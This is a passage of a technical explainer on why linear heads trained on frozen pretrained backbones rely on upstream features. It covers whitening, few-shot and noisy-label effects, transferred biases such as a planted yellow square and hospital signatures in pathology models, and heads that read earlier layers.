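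On MultiNLI, whitening made the new head rely on directions with less variance, but its worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Negation words may not correspond to a high-variance direction in a language model, and they can be relevant to whether one sentence contradicts another. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the spurious features are the high-variance ones.

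Whitening can also let the head memorise labels when there are about as many examples as coordinates. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening scales them up enough for the head to use them. Holstege and colleagues used an adjusted estimate of the variances to reduce this problem. In their experiments, adding whitening to Deep Feature Reweighting improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets.

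All their backbones had trained on the same task as the head. For a new task, Lauditi and colleagues' model gives a more specific reason to expect the old feature to have the larger variance. In that model, upstream training multiplies the variance along Alice's direction by $1 + \chi$ and does not change the variance along Bob's, so a spike of $\chi = 24$ would give the variances in the worked example.

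But strong upstream features aren't always the high-variance ones in Bob's data, because variance depends on the images as well as the backbone. If hardly any of his photographs contain an animal, the direction that separates cats from dogs will barely vary in them, however strongly Alice's network responds to animals. Features that are irrelevant to both tasks, such as lighting, can also vary more than either task's own feature. In these cases, a norm penalty favours features other than Alice's, and whitening could even reduce the size of the weights needed to use hers.

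### When there are only a few examples

Two independent features almost always have some chance correlation in a sample. In a small dataset of 25 examples, this correlation is typically around 0.2, which is enough for the unprocessed head in the table of responses to rely slightly on $a$.

The problem becomes severe with one example per class. *Less is More* (Luo, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two classes and two coordinates. The first coordinate has class averages of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 within each class. The second has averages of −10 and 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The first separates the classes better because its averages are further apart relative to its spread.

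| Training examples per class | Classifier | First coordinate only | Both coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear head | 90.8% | 75.9% |
| 500 | Linear head | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| 500 | Nearest class average | 95.2% | 84.4% |

With one example per class, the head's weights point from one example to the other. The second coordinate has a larger scale, so the examples are usually much further apart along it, and it dominates the output. With 500 examples, a linear head also accounts for the spread within each class and gives the second coordinate a suitably small weight, which makes that coordinate useful.

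A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class average never makes this correction. Its accuracy is 84.4%, close to the 84.1% that the second coordinate would give alone, which suggests that the classifier hardly uses the better coordinate.

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in pretrained networks. They took a ResNet-50 and tasks with five types of aircraft and one training photograph of each. They ranked the coordinates for each task by

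$$\omega_k = \frac{|\mu_{1k} - \mu_{2k}|}{\sigma_{1k} + \sigma_{2k}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a coordinate's average and standard deviation in each of two classes, and averaged this over all pairs of classes. About 1% of the coordinates were enough to match the accuracy of the full representation. The best 5%, around 110 coordinates, reduced the error from 56.9% to 50.9%. The advantage of discarding coordinates disappeared once there were dozens of examples per class.

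The useful coordinates also differed from task to task. More than 85% of the coordinates ranked among the ten most important for at least one pair of aircraft types. By contrast, the ten coordinates with the largest average values nearly always came from the same 1% of the representation, and most of those had little importance for most tasks. Luo and colleagues didn't identify which input features the large coordinates respond to, so this mismatch between size and importance isn't direct evidence that few-shot heads rely on the upstream classes.

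Bob can't select the right coordinates, because the ranking uses averages and spreads from far more data than he has. When Luo and colleagues estimated these averages and spreads from a few examples, the estimates were too noisy to show which coordinates to remove. Rescaling all the coordinates by a rough importance score, estimated from randomly cropped copies of the training images, worked better, though it usually raised accuracy by less than five points.

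### Wrong labels push the other way

Mistakes in Bob's labels have nearly the opposite effect. A head with many coordinates and a weak penalty can fit some of the mistakes, and the low-variance directions let it fit more of them.

In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) froze three ImageNet networks and fitted new heads to 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with up to 40% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. They fitted each head to only the highest-variance principal directions of the frozen features and varied how many directions they included. They tested every head on correct labels.

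| Backbone | No wrong labels, all directions | 40% wrong, all directions | 40% wrong, best number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 64.0% | 76.7% (about 40 of 512) |
| VGG-16 | 80.7% | 60.4% | 73.2% (about 60 of 512) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.8% | 49.0% | 85.0% (about 60 of 1,280) |

Using all or nearly all the directions worked best when the labels were correct, but the low-variance directions did more harm than good when many labels were wrong. Part of the gain from dropping them comes from having fewer inputs, since the same number of random directions recovered 27 of the 36 points for EfficientNet-B0. The rest comes from keeping the directions with the most variance. In each network, the 40 highest-variance directions contained at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages.

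Wang and Zhang also kept all the directions and tuned the strength of the norm penalty on 1,000 correctly labelled images. In every noisy setting, this did better than choosing how many directions to keep, and it reached 85.9% for EfficientNet-B0 at 40% noise.

Either remedy could be a problem for Bob if his feature lies in a low-variance direction. The directions that matter for CIFAR-10's classes already have a large variance, because it shows animals and vehicles, much like ImageNet. Truncation may delete a low-variance feature, and by the $v_k^2/\lambda_k$ rule, a stronger penalty discourages the head from using Bob's feature more than it discourages using Alice's. Protecting the head against wrong labels would then increase the share of its output that comes from her feature whenever the two are correlated in his data. Whitening makes low-variance directions easier for the head to use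 again, but these include the ones that help it memorise wrong labels.

### What raises and lowers reliance on the upstream feature

Mohamud and Brink's experiment at $\beta = 0$ has few of the conditions that favour the upstream feature. Bob's labels are correct, he has tens of thousands of images, and the left digit is independent of his label. The most likely remaining causes of any strong reliance on the left digit are therefore that the representation mixes the digits or that the head was trained too little. At higher $\beta$, correlation between the left digit and his label is another likely cause.

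| Condition when the head trains | Effect on reliance on the upstream feature |
|---|---|
| The upstream feature is correlated with the new label | Raises it, more so if the representation contains a noisy version of the new feature |
| All combinations of the new label and the upstream feature are equally common | Lowers it, if the backbone contains a usable version of the new feature |
| The upstream feature has the larger variance, and the head has a norm penalty or stops early | Amplifies any correlation, including one that arises by chance |
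| Whitening before the fit | Lowers it if the upstream feature has the larger variance, and may raise it otherwise |
| Very few examples | Raises it if the upstream feature has a large variance |
| Many wrong labels and a weak penalty | Moves reliance towards low-variance directions, whichever features those contain |
| Many wrong labels and a strong penalty | Shrinks the response to every feature, but least for those with a large variance |

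## Do the pretrained model's flaws carry over to the downstream model?

Bob can balance, whiten or enlarge his own training data, but he usually can't change what Alice trained on. Her network may have learned to associate two things only because they appeared together in her photographs. If one of them never appears in Bob's images, he won't see the problem in his test accuracy, and his model may fail when it later encounters that thing.

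### A yellow square on the dogs

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted such a flaw by pasting a small yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, leaving the labels unchanged, and training a ResNet-18 on the result. Dogs account for 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the network could learn to associate the square with those classes. They then froze the network's weights and trained a new output layer on other image datasets whose training images had no such squares.

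To measure the effect on a new model $C$, they added the square to test images, an operation written $T$, and computed the attack success rate:

$$\Pr\big[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \;\big|\; C(x) = y\,\big] .$$

The attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong once the square is added. Like a swap test, adding the square changes one input feature and keeps the others. The square can also cause errors by hiding part of the object, so Salman and colleagues repeated the procedure with a backbone trained on unaltered ImageNet. Across the new tasks, the attack succeeded more often with the backbone trained on altered ImageNet.

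Even a small fraction of marked images was enough for the flaw to carry over. Putting the square on more of the dog images made the original model more sensitive to it, but the retrained models' sensitivity showed no clear trend. How strongly Alice's model responds to a flaw may therefore be a poor predictor of how strongly Bob's will.

When Salman and colleagues trained all the layers on the new task instead of only the last one, the effect was weaker but still present. In a comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10, the flaw carried over with every frozen backbone, but with full fine-tuning, all except ResNet-18 seemed more robust.

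### Why the new data may not correct it

Salman and colleagues explain the result with a linear classifier that starts from Alice's weights $w_{\text{src}}$ and trains on Bob's examples. For logistic loss, the gradient on example $i$ is

$$\big(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i ,$$

which is a multiple of the input $x_i$. After any number of steps, the weights are therefore $w = w_{\text{src}} + \sum_i c_i x_i$ for some numbers $c_i$. If a direction $v$ is at right angles to all of Bob's inputs, then

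$$w \cdot v = w_{\text{src}} \cdot v ,$$

and the classifier responds to $v$ exactly as Alice's did. Such directions always exist when Bob has fewer examples than input dimensions. His data exert no pressure on them.

The argument needs a change when only the output layer is retrained, because Bob's head starts from fresh weights and inherits nothing from Alice's head. The flaw has to come through the backbone. Let $m$ be 1 if the square is present and 0 otherwise, let $b$ be Bob's feature, with variance one, and suppose the frozen backbone outputs

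$$h_1 = b + 3m, \qquad h_2 = m .$$

In Bob's training data $m$ is always 0, so $h_1$ equals $b$ and $h_2$ is zero. A head with a weight of 1 on $h_1$ fits the data perfectly. The weight on $h_2$ gets no gradient, so it stays near its starting value, close to zero. When a square appears, the output jumps by 3. A weight of −3 on $h_2$ would have cancelled the jump, but nothing in the training data favours that weight over any other.

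Bob could try to make the output layer ignore the square by adding squares to half of his training images, regardless of class. In the example, least-squares fitting then gives the weights $(1, -3)$, and the square has no effect on the output. This works only because $h_2$ carries the square separately. If the backbone passed on $h_1$ alone, the best weight would be 0.31, and a square would still move the output by 0.92, three times as much as a one-standard-deviation change in $b$.

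Salman and colleagues tried this remedy by adding the square uniformly across the classes of the new task. It removed the effect completely with full fine-tuning, but not with a frozen backbone. This is what one would expect if ImageNet training had mixed the square into features the new head needs, in a way no linear head could completely undo.

### People, faces and tennis balls

Natural flaws are rarely as distinct as a yellow square, so Salman and colleagues tested a more realistic case. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. They then retrained it on 485 photographs of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. Whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole network, the resulting model was highly sensitive to the presence of people.

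The test for sensitivity to people compared accuracy on photographs with and without them, but these photographs also differ in other ways. Even a network pretrained on images without people was slightly sensitive, perhaps because of other objects in the pictures. The evidence for an inherited flaw is therefore the difference in sensitivity between the two backbones.

In another experiment, the upstream model was trained to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA portraits of 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, and only 1,000 each of young men and old women. When the downstream data contained only women, half of them old, the downstream model still tended to classify men as old. This fits the argument about missing directions, because gender doesn't vary in the downstream data.

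But the bias also persisted when men made up 20% or 50% of the faces in the downstream data, with equal numbers of old and young people of each gender. Gender then varied but was useless for the task, so training should have discouraged reliance on it. In all three cases, the model was more sensitive to gender than one built on an unbiased backbone, whether its layers were frozen or fully trained.

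Salman and colleagues also looked for flaws that nobody had planted or amplified. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, and a network trained on it tends to predict these classes when a round yellow shape or a wire pattern covers part of a picture. CIFAR-10 has neither class. When the researchers overlaid the patterns on CIFAR-10 test images, models transferred from ImageNet shifted their predictions heavily towards particular classes, while the predictions of models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 barely changed. Pretraining clearly caused the shift. But a pretrained network might react strongly to any bold pattern, so linking the shift to ImageNet's tennis balls in particular would also require testing a backbone pretrained on photographs without them.

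### Can better downstream data overwrite the bias?

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained every layer of a ResNet-50 on the downstream task and measured bias as the gap in false positive rates between women and men. The gap is large if, for example, a model often detects bags under the eyes of men who have none but rarely makes that mistake with women.

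One study compared a backbone pretrained to tell men from women with three control backbones, pretrained to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. After fine-tuning on 1,024 images, the gender backbone was no more biased than the controls on seven of eleven facial attributes, but it was more biased on earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the downstream data, and when it was harder to learn than gender. It shrank with more fine-tuning data, and the gender and control backbones became about equally biased after roughly 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eyebags.

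Wang and Russakovsky then changed the downstream data for the eyebags task, in which women originally made up 20% of the people with eyebags. They raised this share by either collecting different images or giving existing ones more weight, and did not change the test data. The results below are for MoCo, a backbone pretrained without labels. The gap is the false positive rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

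| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, different images | Gap, different images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

A modest change in the data removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy slightly. However, some of the original gap came from the downstream data, where eyebags predicted gender. The table therefore shows that Bob's data can control the total bias, but not how much of that bias was inherited from the backbone.

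They found something similar for kinds of objects that were rare or absent in the backbone's pretraining data. An ImageNet backbone fine-tuned on 128 images recognised household objects from a geographically diverse collection 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a backbone pretrained on more diverse photographs. Increasing the share of diverse images in the fine-tuning data from 10% to 20% raised the ImageNet backbone's accuracy to 21.7%.

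Wang and Russakovsky suggest that they disagree with Salman and colleagues because the latter froze layers. They didn't test frozen layers themselves, but Salman and colleagues' own results allow a partial check:

| Downstream data | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Flaw carries over | Carries over, but less |
| Yellow squares spread evenly over the classes | Partly remains | Removed |
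| Faces balanced for age within each gender | Carries over | Carries over |

Freezing explains the disagreement in the middle row, where the data were the same and only the trained layers differed, but not the one in the bottom row. There, full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces left a measurable bias, although Wang and Russakovsky's backbones had converged with less than half as many images.

Part of the remaining conflict comes from different definitions of success. Salman and colleagues asked whether the model was still more biased than one from a clean backbone, while Wang and Russakovsky mostly asked whether the gap had shrunk. The pretraining tasks may matter too. Training a network to name gender encourages it to represent gender separately, as $h_2$ does in the example with the square. A network trained to judge age from skewed data may instead blend gender into its age features,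 which would be harder to undo.

Freezing the backbone doesn't always prevent a correction either. Kirichenko and colleagues got large gains in classifying birds and blond hair by retraining only the head on balanced data. Bob's chances of correcting a flaw this way seem to depend on whether the unwanted feature varies in his data and whether a linear head can separate it from what he needs in the backbone's features.

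### When two images are similar for the wrong reason

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) proposed finding such flaws before training any head, by examining why a backbone gives two images similar representations. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

They measured similarity with the dot product,

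$$h(x)\cdot h(x') = \sum_k h_k(x)\, h_k(x') .$$

Their method, BiLRP, starts with an ordinary attribution map for each coordinate on each image, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. Write $R_i(h_k, x)$ for the part of coordinate $k$ that the map assigns to pixel $i$ of image $x$. The contribution of pixel $i$ in one image together with pixel $j$ in the other is then

$$B_{ij} = \sum_k R_i(h_k, x)\, R_j(h_k, x') .$$

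If the values in each map add up to its coordinate, the contributions of all pairs add up to the similarity. Suppose one coordinate gets 3 from a text label on each of two X-rays, and another gets 1 from the lungs in each. The similarity is $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$, and the pair of text labels accounts for 9 of it. Kauffmann and colleagues added up the contributions of pixel pairs within patches and drew lines between the patches that contributed most.

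Similarities matter for a linear head because of the same algebra that Salman and colleagues used. A head that starts at zero and trains by gradient descent ends with weights of the form $\sum_i c_i h(x_i)$, so its score for a new image is

$$w \cdot h(x) = \sum_i c_i\, h(x_i) \cdot h(x) ,$$

a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the training images. If text dominates the similarities, it can easily dominate the score. But the weights $c_i$ can be positive or negative, so the text contributions may also cancel. A flawed similarity is a warning about the head, and showing that the head relies on the text takes a further test.

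The maps are weaker evidence than the accuracy tests. Sixt and colleagues showed that some forms of relevance propagation give nearly the same map for every output. That flaw can't fully explain the maps here, because different backbones gave clearly different maps for the same pair of photographs.

### A COVID-19 detector, trucks and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues simulated a hospital that had few COVID-19 scans of its own early in the pandemic. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 scans from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of them positive. They trained a classifier on the frozen features of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images and their captions.

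The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%, and it labeled 40% of those without COVID-19 as positive. BiLRP showed that the similarity between pairs of positive scans came from text-like annotations printed on both images.

The text plausibly caused the false alarms, but the evidence doesn't establish this. In the training set, 62% of the GitHub scans were positive and none of the NIH scans were, so anything that revealed a scan's source, including contrast or cropping, would have helped the head. The 40% also amounts to only about ten scans, because the test set had just 25 COVID-negative GitHub scans. Running the same classifier again with the annotations erased would directly test whether the text caused the false alarms.

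Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear heads on ImageNet photographs to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. In CLIP, a logo in the corner contributed to the similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks. In all three backbones pretrained without class labels, the similarities between fish photographs came from the people holding the fish. The researchers then tested the heads on truck images with a logo added to every one, and on fish images that all contained people, with the classes rebalanced.

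| Backbone | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, people in every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Adding a logo changes one feature and leaves the truck in place, so CLIP's loss of 4.5 points is good evidence that its head relied on logos. The fish test instead compares different sets of photographs. The backbone trained with labels lost 2 points on it, which suggests that the pictures with people are somewhat harder for any backbone. Compared with that backbone, Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more, SimCLR 1.6 more and CLIP only 0.7 more.

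These flaws arise differently from the yellow square. CLIP learned by matching images with captions, and reading text in the images helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. This training made text or people prominent in the backbones' features. The new head then learned a false rule about trucks or fish from a correlation in its own training data, so the backbones did not need to have learned one.

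Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP itself rather than the output layer. In an early layer, they removed the feature maps that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks was then 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% with the logo, so the repair removed nearly all of the accuracy drop caused by the logo. They argue that this is better than correcting every downstream model separately. One drawback is that a later user may need the model to read text, such as shop signs.

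### The hospital's signature on a tissue slide

This problem may have the most practical importance in pathology. Pathology foundation models are large networks pretrained on microscope images of stained tissue. Researchers usually freeze them and train a small model on top, for example to detect a tumour. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so the images contain signs of which hospital they came from.

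de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten such models on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 nearest neighbours in the representation, and defined a robustness index as

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}} .$$

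Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1 (1.2). Logistic regression on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 got a patch's cancer type wrong, the closest neighbours that caused the error came from the patch's own centre in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

A network can pick up the signature without being trained on tissue. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) could identify the centre from the features of all 20 pathology models they tested, with balanced accuracies of 0.91 to 1.00, and from those of a DINOv2 model trained on everyday photographs, at 0.91. The pathology models differed more in how prominent the signature was. Grisi and colleagues compared each patch's distance to similar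 tissue from other centres with its distance to different tissue from its own centre. For a typical patch, the similar tissue was closer in 13 of the 20 models, and the different tissue was closer in the other seven.

### Do the downstream models use it?

A nearest-neighbour classifier can't learn to ignore a large but useless difference in the features of two inputs, as a trained output layer can. The nearest-neighbour results therefore aren't enough to establish what a trained output layer relies on.

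Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, tested trained models by reversing the correlation between hospital and class. Each hospital supplied slides of only one class for training and only the other class for testing. For comparison, they also divided the same slides so that the classes were mixed within hospitals. The backbones stayed frozen, but the trained part included a small network to combine the many patches that make up each slide.

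| Backbone | Lung cancer, mixed | Lung cancer, reversed | Sarcoma, mixed | Sarcoma, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 94.3% | 79.6% | 94.0% | 22.4% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 93.8% | 79.7% | 94.7% | 30.7% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 77.3% | 91.9% | 39.2% |

A model that used only the tissue would score about the same in both tests. Because both tasks have two classes, a model that used only the hospital would get every reversed slide wrong. The sarcoma models were therefore relying mostly on the hospital, while the lung models still relied mostly on the tissue.

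Such a perfect pairing of hospital and class is extreme, and it leaves nothing in the training data to indicate which of the two a model should use. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, varied the strength of the association in five steps. They used six frozen models, four datasets with two hospitals each, and test sets in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. Accuracy fell consistently as the association in the training data grew. The size of the fall depended on the frozen model, and two models pretrained on images with text, CONCH and KEEP, lost notably little accuracy on breast cancer even when the association was strong.

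The prominence of the hospital signature also helps predict the damage. Grisi and colleagues found that linear heads lost less accuracy to a hospital shortcut when tissue dominated the distances in the representation. That fits the effect of a norm penalty, which favours high-variance directions because they need smaller weights. Decodability is more informative here than it was for patient attributes in chest X-rays, perhaps because their probe classified patches by their nearest neighbours. Its results therefore depended on how large the hospital differences were as well as on whether they existed.

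A downstream model can keep relying on pretrained features even when they don't help it predict the outcome in the training data. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, trained models to predict survival in colorectal cancer from eight frozen backbones. They had scans of every training slide from each of two scanners, so the choice of scanner couldn't predict the outcome. To test the models, they scanned one slide per patient on five scanners, three of them not used in training, and added another slide of the same tumour, prepared by a British laboratory.

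Scanning the same slide twice is a nearly ideal swap test because only the scanner changes. Across all pairs of images from the same patient, the predicted outcome class agreed about 75% of the time with Hibou-L and 85% to 91% with six of the other models. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the two slides. But a prognosis that depends on the scanner is a flaw, and it would not have shown up in a test set from a single scanner.

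*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) found robustness deficits in all 20 backbones, and the less robust ones could cause serious diagnostic errors downstream. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

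Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve pathology foundation models were consistently more robust than ordinary convolutional networks under eleven realistic image changes. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* reports encouraging robustness on soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Frozen pathology features can therefore be more robust than those of older networks and still pass hospital-specific patterns on to the downstream model.

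### Correcting the head or the backbone

Standardising the images or features has had limited success. Lin and colleagues adjusted the stain colours of breast cancer images from 13 institutions, and a classifier using UNI's features still identified the institution 50% of the time, down from 68%. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, which estimates each hospital's average shift and scale in the features and removes them. Their combined score for accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 comparisons and rose in 14.

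Henriksen and colleagues had more success by changing how the downstream model trains. If $x$ and $x'$ are two scans of the same slide, their most effective addition to the loss penalises the squared difference between the predictions. For a linear head it would be

$$\lambda\,\big(w \cdot (h(x) - h(x'))\big)^2 .$$

This penalty discourages only responses to differences between the scans, whereas an ordinary norm penalty discourages all large weights. Adding it, along with another term that pulls together the features of matching patches, raised agreement above 93% for six of the eight backbones. In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC for Virchow2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Since the backbones hadn't changed, their features must have contained better tissue information than the conventionally trained models were using. However, the method needs paired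 scans for training, which are expensive.

Changing the backbone can help every later user. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised a version of the robustness index for every pathology model tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. But on one dataset, in every model, neighbouring patches became slightly less likely to share a tissue class. Henriksen and colleagues cite an argument for leaving backbones as informative as possible, because a detail irrelevant to one task may matter for another.

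## What changes when earlier layers are read or retrained?

When Bob retrains only the last layer, he can't change the backbone, and his head reads only the backbone's final output. If his model relies too much on Alice's feature, either restriction could be the cause, and he can lift them separately. He can keep the backbone frozen and let the head read its earlier layers, or he can fine-tune every layer and still give the head only the final output.

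### Reading earlier layers of a frozen backbone

Each layer computes its output from the layers below it, so an earlier layer contains at least as much information about the input as a later one, though perhaps in a form that a linear head can't read. Suppose the last layer outputs only $a + 0.5\,b$, so Alice's feature $a$ accounts for 80% of the variance in Bob's predictions. If an earlier layer outputs $a - 0.5\,b$, a head that reads both layers can subtract the earlier output from the later one to get $b$ exactly.

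Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, built heads that read every layer. They averaged each layer's activations over small patches, scaled each layer's features to the same overall length, and joined them into one vector, which can have more than a million entries. A head this large would overfit a small dataset, so they first trained it with a penalty called group lasso,

$$\sum_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_c w_{ci}^2} ,$$

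where $w_{ci}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for class $c$. The penalty pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. They then ranked the features by $s_i$, kept the top fraction, often a few thousand, and trained a new head on those alone. A feature that helps only by cancelling part of another can also get a large weight, so it can survive the selection.

They tested this on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. These are the average accuracies by type of task:

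| Tasks | Head on last layer | Head2Toe | Full fine-tuning | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs (7) | 65.2% | 70.5% | 63.0% | 26.9% |
| Satellite and medical images (4) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 80.3% | 65.8% |
| Rendered images (8) | 38.1% | 53.7% | 55.9% | 43.6% |
| All (19) | 57.0% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 42.1% |

Almost all of the gain on natural photographs comes from SVHN, the house-number dataset in Mohamud and Brink's experiment, where accuracy rose from 47.5% to 84.1%. The average for the other six tasks barely changed. ImageNet training does little to keep digits distinguishable in a network's last layer, but the earlier layers evidently still contained the information needed to tell them apart.

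Evci and colleagues measured how close a task is to ImageNet by how much a head trained on the last layer outperforms a network trained from scratch. The gain from adding the best single earlier layer for each task had a correlation of −0.75 with this closeness score, so tasks further from ImageNet tended to gain more. Part of that correlation comes from the score itself, because a poor result for the last-layer head lowers the score and also leaves more room for improvement. Simply having more features also helps. Adding the best single layer raised average accuracy by 3.5%, and joining the last layers of two separately trained ImageNet networks came within about one point of that gain.

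The Head2Toe paper concludes that its method outperforms fine-tuning on tasks far from ImageNet, but the results are mixed. Fine-tuning did better on rendered images, mainly because of one task, locating a small shape, on which it reached 94.8% and Head2Toe reached 64.9%. With a vision transformer as the backbone, fine-tuning led by more on the rendered images, although the two methods tied over all 19 tasks. A head can't select a feature that no layer of the backbone has computed in a usable form.

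### Is the missing information in earlier layers?

In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2026), Ciernik, Morik and colleagues ran a larger test with nine frozen vision transformers and 20 datasets. The transformers came in three sizes of three types: CLIP, DINOv2 and networks trained on labelled images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each one, plus a summary vector that a standard head reads. The researchers took the summary vector and the average of the patch vectors from every layer, and trained a small attention module to weight them for each image before a linear classifier. They measured the gain in accuracy over a linear head on the last summary vector, in percentage points:

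| What the new head reads | House numbers | Traffic signs | Facial expressions | Diabetic eye disease | Pet breeds | Mean of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, summary and average, with attention | 7.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Last layer, every patch, with attention | 30.3 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 5.3 |
| All layers, summaries and averages, linear | 24.4 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 | −2.0 | 3.8 |
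| All layers, summaries and averages, with attention | 27.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

Reading every patch of the last layer helped almost as much on average as reading all the layers, and it helped more on house numbers. Much of what a standard head misses on these tasks is therefore still in the last layer and is lost only when the network condenses the patches into one vector. Earlier layers helped more on eye disease and facial expressions, and gave more consistent gains across datasets.

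The attention module put most of its weight on the last layers for ordinary photographs, and more on the middle layers for satellite images and faces. These weights show which layers the head reads, but not which input features it relies on. Unlike the attribution map for a linear head, the map here is not a fixed mixture of coordinate maps, because the module's weights change from image to image.

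Neither study swapped features to test reliance, and accuracy puts only a loose limit on reliance. Suppose someone could swap an irrelevant feature in the house-number images without making the images unusual. By the same argument as for Bob's two-digit images, the swap could change at most 32% of Head2Toe's predictions, given its 84.1% accuracy. At 47.5% accuracy, the argument gives no limit.

### Where a shortcut enters the network

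Earlier layers may also give the head easier access to a spurious feature. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to reliance on such a feature. They divided each of four architectures into six blocks, the last being the output layer, and prepared a skewed and a clean version of each dataset. In skewed CIFAR-10, for example, a clearly visible handwritten digit in the corner nearly always matched the class, while in the clean version the digit was random.

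They trained hybrid networks in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data. A hybrid and an ordinary network trained side by side from the same starting weights, on matching batches, and shared some of their blocks. The only difference in the data was therefore the correlation. Let $E_c$ and $E_s$ be the error rates, on clean test images, of networks trained entirely on clean and entirely on skewed data. For the first $i$ blocks, they defined

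$$\text{encoding} = E_s - E(\text{first } i \text{ clean, rest skewed}),$$

$$\text{forgetting} = E(\text{first } i \text{ skewed, rest clean}) - E_c .$$

Encoding is the damage that clean early blocks prevent, even though the later blocks learn from skewed data. Forgetting is the damage that remains when the early blocks learn from skewed data and the later ones from clean data. The table shows how much each further block adds, as a share of $E_s - E_c$, for a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights:

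| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, digit in corner | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Forgetting, digit in corner | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Encoding, gender as a cue for hair colour | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |

Earlier blocks mostly encode the spurious feature, and later blocks lose the useful one. The depth at which the network encodes a feature varies by feature, with the simple digit encoded earlier than gender.

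The earlier layers can keep a useful feature even when the output layer has "forgotten" it. With the corner digit, the error was 4.3% for the network trained on clean data and 25.3% for the one trained on skewed data. Training only the output layer on clean data, and all the layers below it on skewed data, would give an error of about 9%. The lower layers still contained most of what the output layer needed, which agrees with the large gains Kirichenko and colleagues got from refitting only the output layer.

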